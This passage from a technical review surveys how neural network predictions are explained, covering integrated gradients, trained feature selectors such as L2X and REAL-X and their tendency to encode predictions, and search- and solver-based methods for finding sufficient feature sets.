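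A better check is whether the individual scores have stopped changing. *GNN-VIEW* compares the scores from m steps with those from 2m. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides a prediction among routes through a network, compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. In its experiment on images of the digit 3, the error in the sum was already below 1% with eight steps, the fewest tested. The researchers still used 64 steps, where the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

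### Where to place the steps

Evenly spaced steps waste computation on the part of the path where the class probability barely changes. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives an example image whose class probability reaches 0.83 at α = 0.25 and only 0.89 at the end of the path. Bhat and Raychowdhury divide the path into a few intervals, measure how much the probability changes across each, and assign steps in proportion to the square root of that change. They use the square root because direct proportion left the intervals with little change almost no steps. On the classifier Inception-v3, their scheme needed 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps than even spacing to bring the sum equally close to its correct total.

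Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the points once for each network. They use 200 images to estimate where the gradients change fastest, which for Inception-v3 is around α = 0.1, and then apply the same points to every image. Over about 40,000 images, the average error in the sum was:

| Steps | Evenly spaced | Chosen points |
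|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Careful placement helps when computation is limited. At 128 steps it makes almost no difference, and even the average error is above the 5% limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Swain and Singhi acknowledge that the error in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error in the scores, because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

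Another option is to design the network so that a short sum computes the integral exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLUs in a network for graph-structured data with quadratic functions. With L of these quadratic blocks, each gradient along the path is a polynomial in α of degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such a polynomial exactly using 2^(L−1) suitably placed points, so three blocks require only four gradients. The method doesn't guarantee exactness for an ordinary network that is already trained.

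### What the method was used to find

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. In their example, the scores were concentrated on a few small areas that matched visible lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries. They suggested that specialists could use maps of these scores to decide borderline cases, but did not test whether the maps improved anyone's decisions.

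One text experiment used a classifier trained to predict what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. The scores mostly agreed with rules that people had already written, for instance that "how many" calls for a number. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" calls for a number too. They exposed a bad rule as well. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the classifier counted the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer. In the translation network, most of the score for the German word "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "morgen" went to "morning".

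The 2016 paper also used attributions to investigate the Inception classifier's mistakes. In one photograph of two objects, the scores for the network's label and for the correct label each fell on the matching object, so the researchers suspected that the network had recognised both but ranked them wrongly. In another, the scores for "mantis" fell on a cricket, which they took as a sign of a more serious fault in recognition. Both diagnoses are plausible interpretations of the attributions, but the researchers did not confirm either by repairing the suspected fault.

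Their most convincing case comes from chemistry, because they could confirm it by examining the network's design. The network predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target. Five carbon atoms in one molecule all received a score of 0.0043, although they had different neighbours; for example, one was bonded to an oxygen atom and another was not. The researchers found that the network had only one convolution layer, the type of layer that combines information about an atom with information about its surroundings. As a result, atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to. Networks with two or more such layers did not have the problem.

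The faulty network still predicted well, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an atom's type and bonds may already contain most of the information its neighbours would add, in which case a much simpler model could do as well. The discovery does not show that integrated gradients was necessary, because if a network treats several atoms identically, their local gradients are identical too. Saturation might, however, have made those gradients too small to notice.

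For a related network with more layers, the researchers used completeness to calculate how much different groups of inputs contributed to the prediction score. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%. The researchers also showed the attributions for 100 active molecules to a few chemists, who immediately recognised important chemical groups such as aromatic rings.

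### Interactions and correlated features

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged two limits. They described both as limits of the attribution problem itself, which affect any method that assigns scores to individual input features.

The scores cannot express how features work together. A molecule might bind to its target only if it has certain atoms and also certain bonds between them, but a list of scores has no place for "only if". The two-feature functions make this concrete. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for all three of these:

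| Function | What the features do |
|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | Either one is enough |
| x1·x2 | Both are necessary |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | Each adds half, whatever the other does |

The scores alone don't show whether removing x1 would leave the output at 1 or reduce it to 0.5 or 0. The 2017 paper also acknowledges that the method does not address the logic the network uses.

Correlated features cause a different problem. If two features almost always occur together, training can put the weight on either one or divide it between them, with hardly any effect on accuracy. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in all the training data. The models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 then make the same predictions on that data, but at (1, 1) their scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Each set of scores is correct for its own model. A chemist who wants to know which of two correlated properties makes a molecule active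 would learn only which one this network happened to use.

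## Training a model to select the informative features

The scores from integrated gradients don't show whether one feature is enough for a prediction or several are necessary together. The feature-selection view starts from this question and holds that an explanation should identify, for each input, the features that carry the information behind the prediction. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) called this task instance-wise feature selection and introduced L2X, a method that trains a neural network to do it.

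### What it means to keep only some features

Write S for a set of features, x_S for their values in the input x, and p(y | x) for the probability of label y given the whole input. The task is to find the smallest S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

holds for every label y. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out that p can stand either for a trained model or for the process that generated the data. The explanation is about the model in the first case and about the data in the second.

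The left-hand side is the average prediction over all inputs that share the values x_S, weighted by how common those inputs are. This differs from the model's output with the missing features set to zero. For example, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the output is min(1, x1 + x2). At (1, 1), either feature alone is still enough. At (0, 0), knowing that x1 = 0 leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the smallest sufficient set contains both features. If x2 always equalled x1 in the data, one feature would be enough at (0, 0) as well.

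### How L2X learns to choose

L2X starts with a trained classifier and the number of features to keep, k. It trains a selector network to score the features of each input and a predictor network to reproduce the classifier's output from the selected features.

The objective is the mutual information between the selected features and the classifier's response Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

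I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S)] − E[log p(Y)].

E is the average over inputs and responses. The second term does not depend on the selection, so the best selector picks the features that best predict the classifier's response.

A direct calculation is infeasible because finding p(Y | x_S) requires averaging the classifier's output over every input that shares the selected values, and because there are far too many sets to try. A 400-word review contains about 2.6 × 10^19 different sets of ten words.

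L2X deals with the first obstacle by replacing p with an approximation q, for which

E[log p(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log q(Y | X_S)].

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are the same. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Training raises it by making q more accurate and by selecting more informative features. The predictor supplies q for every possible set of features. It receives an input of the usual length, with zeros in place of the unselected features.

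The second obstacle remains because a feature is either in the set or out of it. A small change to the selector's weights usually leaves the set as it was, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. During training, L2X therefore uses a continuous substitute for selection, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

1. The selector computes a score for each feature.
2. The program adds random noise to each score, equal to −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
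3. It divides the results by a small number called the temperature (0.1 in these experiments) and applies softmax. Usually one feature gets a value near 1 and the rest get values near 0.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new noise until it has k sets of values, and takes the largest value for each feature.
5. It multiplies each feature by that value and passes the result to the predictor.

Gradients can pass through all of these steps, so backpropagation can train both networks together. After training, L2X drops the noise and the predictor and keeps the k features with the highest scores. Explaining a new input takes one pass through the selector. LIME needs thousands of runs of the original classifier, and so does Kernel SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of the other features.

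Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic datasets in which they knew the relevant features. In one, the label depended on the product of two random numbers, so neither was informative without the other. In another, the first feature determined which of the others mattered. L2X ranked the relevant features higher than five other methods did on this second dataset and one other. It tied for first with DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP on the product dataset, and every method did well on the remaining one. The researchers set k to the true number of relevant features, which a user would not normally know.

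They then explained three classifiers trained on real data, two for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits:

| Classifier | Features kept | Classifier's label unchanged | People agree with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, by word | 10 words | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Reviews, by sentence | 1 sentence | 84–85% | 77.4% |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

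For the third column, they ran the original classifier with everything except the selected features replaced by zeros. For the last column, they showed crowd workers only the selected text from 500 reviews. Workers who saw ten words agreed with the classifier about as often as people who read whole reviews, who agreed with it 83.3% of the time. The results show that one can recover the classifier's answer from the selected features, but not whether the classifier relied on them.

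### Letting the number of features vary

A fixed k forces an input with one decisive feature to have as long an explanation as an input that needs ten. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, removes this restriction. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of inclusion, and training minimises

−log q(y | x_S) + λ·|S|,

where |S| is the number of features kept and λ is the price of each one. Keeping a feature pays off only if it raises the log-probability of the label by more than λ.

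INVASE samples sets of features instead of relaxing the selection, and makes the successful sets more probable, a technique from reinforcement learning. A third network, which receives all the features, provides a benchmark that makes this training less noisy. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) report in *Hide&Seek* that INVASE produces good results but is slow to train. The user also has to choose λ instead of k, and Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) say in *Explainability as statistical inference* that the best λ is hard to find in practice.

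Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, also object to a fixed k. In their method, the selector only generates altered copies of the input. Another network uses these copies to learn linear approximations of the classifier, much as LIME does, but without fitting a new model for every input. The method returns a score for each feature and each class, so a user can also see which features favoured a class the classifier rejected.

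### Signalling the answer through the selection

Jethani and colleagues raised the main objection to L2X and INVASE. The selector receives the whole input, so it can predict the class and encode that prediction in its choice of features, which the predictor can then decode.

Take inputs with three features and two equally common classes. The third feature is positive for class A and negative for class B, and the first two are random numbers unrelated to the class. A selector that may keep only one feature could keep the third. But it could also keep feature 1 for every input in class A and feature 2 for every input in class B:

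| Class | Input | Predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, −1.2, 2.0) | (0.4, 0, 0) |
| B | (0.7, 0.3, −1.5) | (0, 0.3, 0) |

Suppose feature 3 determines whether an input belongs to class A or B, and features 1 and 2 are unrelated to the class. A selector can still reveal the class by keeping feature 1 for A and feature 2 for B. Because the two networks train together, the predictor can learn to read the class from which position holds a number, and it is then always right. The L2X objective gives this selector the same score as one that always keeps feature 3, although its explanations name only irrelevant features. The INVASE objective, which adds a penalty of λ for each feature kept, can give a better score to a selector that encodes the class. If the classes are equally common, keeping nothing for A and feature 1 for B gives an average penalty of λ/2, while always keeping feature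 3 gives a penalty of λ.

Jethani and colleagues call this encoding the prediction. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to a joint objective with a size penalty keeps at most one feature per input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the choice of which one to keep is more than enough to signal one of ten digits. When they trained L2X to keep one pixel, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

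Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. One of their examples is predicting the risk of death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can keep only the scan or only the X-ray, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. Troponin then never appears in the explanation, although it affects the prediction for every patient.

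L2X and INVASE were tested on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, where the sign of the eleventh feature determines which of the others affect the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE selected it for 38% to 47%.

### Separating the predictor from the selector

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of inclusion, whatever the input, so the pattern of missing features carries no information about the class. The predictor has to learn p(y | x_S) from the values alone. In the three-feature example, a predictor that receives only feature 1 can do no better than give each class a probability of 50%. A selector trained with this predictor does better by keeping feature 3, as long as λ is below log 2 (about 0.69). On the three synthetic datasets, REAL-X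 kept the eleventh feature every time. It also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE did, at up to 10.7% of its selections compared with at most 3.1%.

EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. It is a separate predictor, also trained on random selections, that tries to recover the label from the features that any selector has kept. If a selector's own predictor does well and EVAL-X does badly, the information was probably in the choice of features and not in their values. On handwritten digits, the results were:

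| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the pixels that L2X kept were almost useless by themselves. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks jointly. Its low score suggests that joint training causes the problem, rather than a difference in optimisation.

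REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its selector was trained with the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses. Jethani and colleagues therefore asked two radiologists to judge the areas the four methods selected in 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. The radiologists ranked the methods by whether these areas provided enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29. The rankings are good evidence that the areas REAL-X selects are medically informative, but weaker evidence about what the classifier used.

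EVAL-X is also reliable only if it estimates p(y | x_S) accurately. With 11 features there are 2,048 possible sets, few enough for the researchers to train a separate model on each. EVAL-X scored at most 0.027 lower than these models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This check isn't feasible for 784 pixels, and Ellinson and colleagues note that one network has to predict well from a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of features.

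### Encoding that remains

Encoding can improve a selection's score even when the predictor ignores the pattern of missing features. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, show this with three random bits, a, b and c. When c = 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. When c = 0, it equals b 90% of the time. Suppose a selector keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Over all inputs, a matches the label only 70% of the time, because it matches only half the time when c = 0. But the selector keeps each bit only when the label depends on it, so the bit it keeps matches the label 90% of the time. EVAL-X gives this selection a better score than keeping c, even though the explanation leaves c out.

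Puli and colleagues define encoding by this gap. A selection encodes if, once the selected values are known, also knowing that the selector chose it changes the probability of the label. They prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In the example, that selection contains c and the bit that c points to. But users usually want short explanations, and if they allow only one feature, the encoding selection can get the highest EVAL-X score. Puli and colleagues instead propose a score called STRIPE-X, which always ranks selections that don't encode above those that do. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a large language model gave for the sentiment of film reviews.

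One of their examples applies to L2X's experiment with crowd workers. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the verdict on the film is "not great". A selector could detect this and keep "terrible" instead, which suggests a bad review more strongly. People who saw only that word would guess the sentiment correctly, even though it describes the day and not the film.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) found encoding in REAL-X as well. The researchers built a problem with ten binary features, small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without encoding for each average number of features kept. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, as did TabNet, a single network that both selects and predicts. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

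Oosterhuis and colleagues use a stricter definition than Puli and colleagues, under which the choice of a set may depend only on the values inside it. For example, if the label is min(1, x1 + x2) for random bits x1 and x2, a selector could keep only x1 when x1 is 1, only x2 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, and both when both are 0. At (0, 1) it keeps only x2. Since x2 = 1 already determines the label, the choice reveals nothing more about the label. But it reveals that x1 is 0, which Oosterhuis and colleagues count as leakage of an unselected feature.

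The method avoids both kinds of leakage by revealing features in steps. Each step depends only on the features already revealed, and the method never drops a feature it has revealed. For min(1, x1 + x2), it could reveal x1 first, stop if x1 is 1, and otherwise reveal x2. This can make an explanation include more features than necessary. At (0, 1), it contains both features although x2 would be enough. The rule for choosing the first feature also has to be the same for every input. On six synthetic datasets with 11 features, the method still predicted at least as well as the other selection methods.

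Other researchers have changed what replaces the missing features. Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are versions of one statistical model, and they consider filling the gaps with zeros its weakest part. They tested this on images that place a digit beside an item of clothing, with the digit as the label, so any pixel selected from the clothing is an error. When selectors kept about 10% of the pixels, filling the gaps with samples from a generative model led to fewer such errors than using zeros, even with REAL-X's separate training.

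Hide&Seek, proposed by Ellinson and colleagues, trains the selector and predictor jointly but mixes each feature with a random value of the same feature from the dataset, in proportions set by the selector. A random value is much harder to recognise as a replacement than a zero. In the example with three random bits, replacing the unselected bits with random values would reduce the accuracy of the encoding selection from 90% to 70%, no better than always keeping bit a. Because Hide&Seek draws each value separately, the mixture can contain unlikely combinations, which a predictor could in principle learn to detect. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They also list REAL-X as free of leakage, whereas Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. However, the tests by Ellinson and colleagues concentrate on features that switch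 others on and off, and REAL-X usually keeps these switching features.

### Selecting by causal effect

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, argue that informative features need not be the ones that cause the output. Their selector maximises I(X_S; Y | X_rest), the information that the selected features add about the output when all the others are known. In practice, it selects the image patches whose removal most reduces the probability of the classifier's original label.

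The two objectives treat duplicate features differently. If x2 is a copy of x1 and either alone determines the output, L2X can select either one. The causal measure is zero for both, because each supplies the same information as the other. The derivation assumes that patches of an image are independent, which rules out duplicates but is unrealistic for most photographs.

Panda and colleagues use the original classifier in place of a trained predictor, so there is no second network that could learn a code. But the classifier then receives images with some patches set to zero, which may be unlike its training data. On images of the digits 3 and 8 with four patches kept, the classifier gave the same label as for the full image 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for L2X. On small photographs of birds and trucks with 40% of the pixels kept, it did so 78% of the time, compared with 66% for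 L2X. L2X did slightly better on clothing images with six patches kept. These tests measure whether the selected patches are enough for the prediction, whereas the selector was trained on the classifier's output when those patches are removed.

### What a trained selector costs

Chen and colleagues timed L2X on 10,000 inputs and found it much faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP, even with training time included. For a handful of inputs, training would probably take more time than it saved, and integrated gradients needs no training at all. But L2X, like LIME, needs only the classifier's outputs, while integrated gradients also needs its gradients.

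L2X's scores only rank the features and do not satisfy completeness, so they cannot show that one feature contributed twice as much as another.

Users also have to trust the selector and, in most of these methods, a predictor that stands in for the original model. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish training on a classifier's outputs from training on the true labels. Selections learned from the labels explain the new selector and predictor, and may not describe an existing classifier. A selector trained on the classifier's outputs can still choose features the classifier doesn't use, because a feature can be informative about an output without being used to compute it. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the classifier uses only x1, both features have the same mutual information with the output, so the selector may choose either one, whereas integrated gradients credits only x1.

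## Searching a single input for a sufficient set of features

A direct search tests candidate sets of features on the classifier itself, so it needs no selector. It removes features from one input, runs the classifier on what remains, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. But it starts from scratch for every input, and Senetaire and colleagues point out that explaining a single image this way takes many passes through the model.

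### Sufficient, minimal and necessary sets

A set of features is sufficient if it preserves the prediction on its own. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one, because a different sufficient set may have fewer features. A set is necessary if removing it, while keeping everything else, changes the prediction.

For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, the possible sets are:

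| Set | Output if only this set remains | Output if only this set is missing | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| {x2} | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 0 | yes, but not minimal | yes |

A method that returns only {x1} is correct, but it omits {x2}. Someone who sees only {x1} might wrongly conclude that changing x1 would change the prediction, when x2 is enough to keep the output at 1.

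### Removing features one by one

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a search called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). It applies when the model's output reaches a threshold τ, such as a probability of 0.7 for one class. To mask a feature, they replace its value with the feature's average over the dataset. The search has five steps:

1. Start with the full input.
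2. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose removal leaves the output highest.
3. Repeat step 2 until every feature is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches τ again. The restored features are one sufficient set.
5. Mask that set and search the other features for another one. Stop when the features outside the sets found so far no longer reach τ.

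In the two-feature example, with τ = 1 and zero as the mask, masking either feature first leaves the output at 1. If the search masks x1 first, then masking x2 reduces the output to 0 and restoring x2 brings it back to 1, so the first set is {x2}. With x1 restored and x2 masked, the output is still 1, so the second set is {x1}.

Unlike single ablation, SIS keeps earlier removals in place, so it eventually leaves the plateau. The plateau can still affect which set it finds first. For min(1, x1/2 + x2/2 + x3) at (1, 1, 1), masking any one feature leaves the output at 1. If the search masks x3 first, its first set is {x1, x2}, although x3 alone is enough.

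The sets SIS returns never share a feature, which keeps their number small but can leave out other sufficient sets. For example, if a function outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are 1, then at (1, 1, 1) each of the three pairs is sufficient. SIS returns one pair and stops, because the remaining feature isn't sufficient by itself.

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature of a set takes the output below τ. They also prove that, if some features lie outside the sets, masking all the sets together takes the output below τ, so the union of the sets is necessary. Neither result rules out a smaller sufficient set that the search did not test. If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the method returns nothing.

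The first sweep through p features runs the model p(p + 1)/2 times, or 80,200 times for a 400-word review. A program can run all the tests in each round as one batch, so the sweep takes 400 batches for the review.

Carter and colleagues tested SIS on a network that predicts how highly a beer review rates the beer's aroma. For comparison, they also ranked the words by other methods' scores and restored them from the top until the prediction reached the threshold:

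| Ranking | Median share of the text needed | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word separately | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The comparison probably understates what integrated gradients can do. Each word is represented by 100 numbers, and the researchers ranked words by adding up the absolute values of the scores for those numbers. A word that strongly lowered the predicted rating therefore ranked as high as one that strongly raised it.

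Carter and colleagues also trained a second network of a different type on the same reviews. A set of words that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other. The sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma were often not sufficient for the first network either.

### Optimising a mask over an image

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so one SIS sweep over individual pixels would take about 1.26 billion runs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, adjust all the pixels at once instead. Their mask gives each pixel a value m between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the image. They propose two objectives, where f is the class score of the masked image and λ sets the weight given to the size of the region:

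- Preservation minimises λ·(sum of m) − f, which looks for a small sufficient region.
- Deletion minimises λ·(sum of 1 − m) + f, which looks for a small necessary region.

In the experiments, gradient descent on the mask took 300 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass. Anyone can check the result by applying the mask and running the classifier, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the region it finds is the smallest possible.

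Because the search follows gradients, a plateau can trap it. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement, the deletion objective is

λ·(2 − m1 − m2) + min(1, m1 + m2).

At (1, 1), slightly reducing either mask value leaves the output at 1 and increases the penalty, so a search that starts there does not move. But for any λ below 0.5, removing both features gives a lower total, and a search that starts from (0, 0) stays there. Fong and Vedaldi start with a blurred circle just large enough to suppress the class score by 99%, which puts the search beyond the plateau.

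Preservation has a different difficulty in this example, where every mask with m1 + m2 = 1 is equally good for λ between 0 and 1. One such mask is (0.5, 0.5), which half-keeps both features and doesn't show that either one alone is enough.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes the trade-off between score and size by fixing the area of the mask. The method finds the mask of that area that gives the highest class score, and repeats this for six areas from 5% to 80% of the image. The explanation is the smallest of these masks whose score matches that of the full image. To keep the mask's values close to 0 or 1, the method sorts them and penalises any difference from the required number of zeros followed by the required number of ones.

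By definition, no smaller mask of the same smoothness would reach that score. In practice, this depends on the search finding the best mask for each area, which it can't guarantee, and on how finely the areas are spaced. Each area takes 1,600 steps, so six areas take 9,600 forward and backward passes.

Fong and colleagues tested whether the strongest point of each method's map fell on the target object. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, with the classifier VGG16, it did so 88.0% of the time for their method and 76.3% for the plain gradient. Always choosing the centre of the image succeeded 69.6% of the time. Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activity with gradients, scored 86.6%, and it did slightly better than their method on ResNet-50. This test does not measure whether the selected region is sufficient.

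### Masks that exploit the classifier

In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than keeping all of it. This can happen because the rest of the image contains evidence against the class, or because the masked image is off-distribution and the classifier responds to it erratically.

Fong and Vedaldi found clear cases of the second problem with deletion. In one photograph, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky, yet the classifier misclassified the image. In another, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup.

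They made three changes to prevent this. They replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image, which creates fewer sharp edges than noise or a constant colour. They shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step, so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. They also optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it to the size of the image, and penalised abrupt changes within it.

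To test the result, they simplified the masks into on-or-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class probabilities fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour, although they had optimised the masks with blur alone. This is good evidence that the location of the masked region mattered more than any fine pattern in the mask. However, smooth masks worked poorly for very small objects.

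### How the replacement changes the answer

Even without such artefacts, whether a set is sufficient depends on how the missing features are filled in. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to fill in a missing feature: with a fixed reference value, with a value drawn independently of the other features, or with a value drawn to fit the features that remain. A stricter option is to require the same prediction for every permitted value of the missing features.

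Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and that both are −1 half the time and 1 the other half. If we keep x1 = 1 in min(1, x1 + x2), the four options give:

| Replacement for x2 | Output | Is {x1} sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Its average, 0 | 1 | yes |
| A random value of x2 from the data | 0 or 1 | half the time |
| A value of x2 that occurs with x1 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| Every value from −1 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | no |

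Carter and colleagues compared the first two options on beer reviews by replacing one randomly chosen word, 10,000 times. On average, both changed the predicted rating by less than 0.001. Using zeros or the code for padding, or deleting the word, caused larger changes, so they chose the average. But a typical SIS result masks about 96% of the words, so a test on single words doesn't establish that the network behaves normally on such an input.

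### Proving that a set is enough

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require the kept features to guarantee the prediction for every permitted value of the removed features. They translate the whole network into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. Linear layers are already equations. For a ReLU with input a, they write a = y − s, where y is the output and both y and s are at least zero. A variable z that can only be 0 or 1 forces y to zero when the unit is off and s to zero when it is on.

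The search again removes features one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Release one feature, and have the solver look for values of all the released features that change the predicted class.
3. If there are none, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Continue until every feature has had one test.

The features that remain fixed form a minimal sufficient set. A plateau around the input doesn't affect this search, because the solver covers the whole permitted range. The minimality guarantee is also stronger than that of SIS. A set that guarantees the prediction for every value of the other features still does so when more features are fixed. So if a set stops being sufficient whenever one feature is removed, none of its smaller subsets is sufficient.

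An input can still have several valid sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when at least one of two whole numbers is positive. For the input (3, 2), either number alone guarantees the output, and the search returns whichever number it tests last. On images of handwritten digits, testing pixels from the top left to the bottom right produced a set made up mostly of pixels at the bottom. The researchers admit that such a set is logically correct but gives little idea why the network chose that digit. Testing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different valid set.

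Each test requires one run of the solver, which can be slow. For networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, trained to distinguish two digits, finding a minimal set took 52.86 seconds on average. These sets contained an average of 63.92% of the 784 pixels, partly because the guarantee covers images unlike any handwritten digit. For example, many dark pixels around a 1 have to stay dark because brightening them could turn it into a 3. Finding the smallest set is much harder, and the researchers couldn't find it for any digit image within an hour.

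### Larger networks

Later methods often let the removed features change only within a small distance of their original values. This makes sufficiency easier to prove, but it can bring back the problem of local flatness. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the output stays at 1 even when both features are free to change by up to 0.25. The minimal sufficient set is therefore empty, and the local gradient is also zero.

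Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this restricted guarantee and speed up the search with a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike, such as units that have all saturated near 1, and keep track of the largest error this could cause. The smaller network gives a range for each class score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

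If the ranges overlap, the program tries the smaller network's counterexample on the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. In the paper's example, only the third of three features is fixed. Merging all three units in a layer gives ranges of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the predicted class, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive. Merging only two of the units gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third feature is enough.

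Bassan and colleagues compared this with verifying the original network directly, with SIS and with Anchors, on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs):

| Method | CIFAR-10: provably sufficient | Time per image | GTSRB: provably sufficient | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 3% | 1.17 s | 17% | 0.14 s |
| SIS | 0% | 554 s | 6% | 95 s |
| Original network | 100% | 1,838 s | 100% | 23,504 s |
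| Merged units | 100% | 1,181 s | 100% | 10,235 s |

Merging reduced the time by 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, but a single traffic sign still took almost three hours. The guarantee for SIS covers only replacement of the removed pixels by averages. The low percentages are consistent with that guarantee, but they show how rarely it extends to every small change in those pixels.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) instead reduces the number of solver queries to one per explanation. VeriX, an earlier method, needs one per feature. The result is a set of inequalities, such as 2·x1 + x3 ≥ 7, rather than a list of features to keep. On digit images of up to 50 by 50 pixels, its running time grew more slowly than VeriX's as the images got larger, but faster as the network got deeper.

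Searching long inputs to language models also takes a lot of computation. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) adopts the SIS criteria to study language models for code. For an input of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first SIS sweep would take 500,500 runs of the model. Bassan and colleagues discuss extending their method to language, but small changes are harder to interpret in language. A region close to the numbers that represent one word may contain no other word, so a guarantee within that region might not cover any real substitution.

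## Whether the axioms single out integrated gradients

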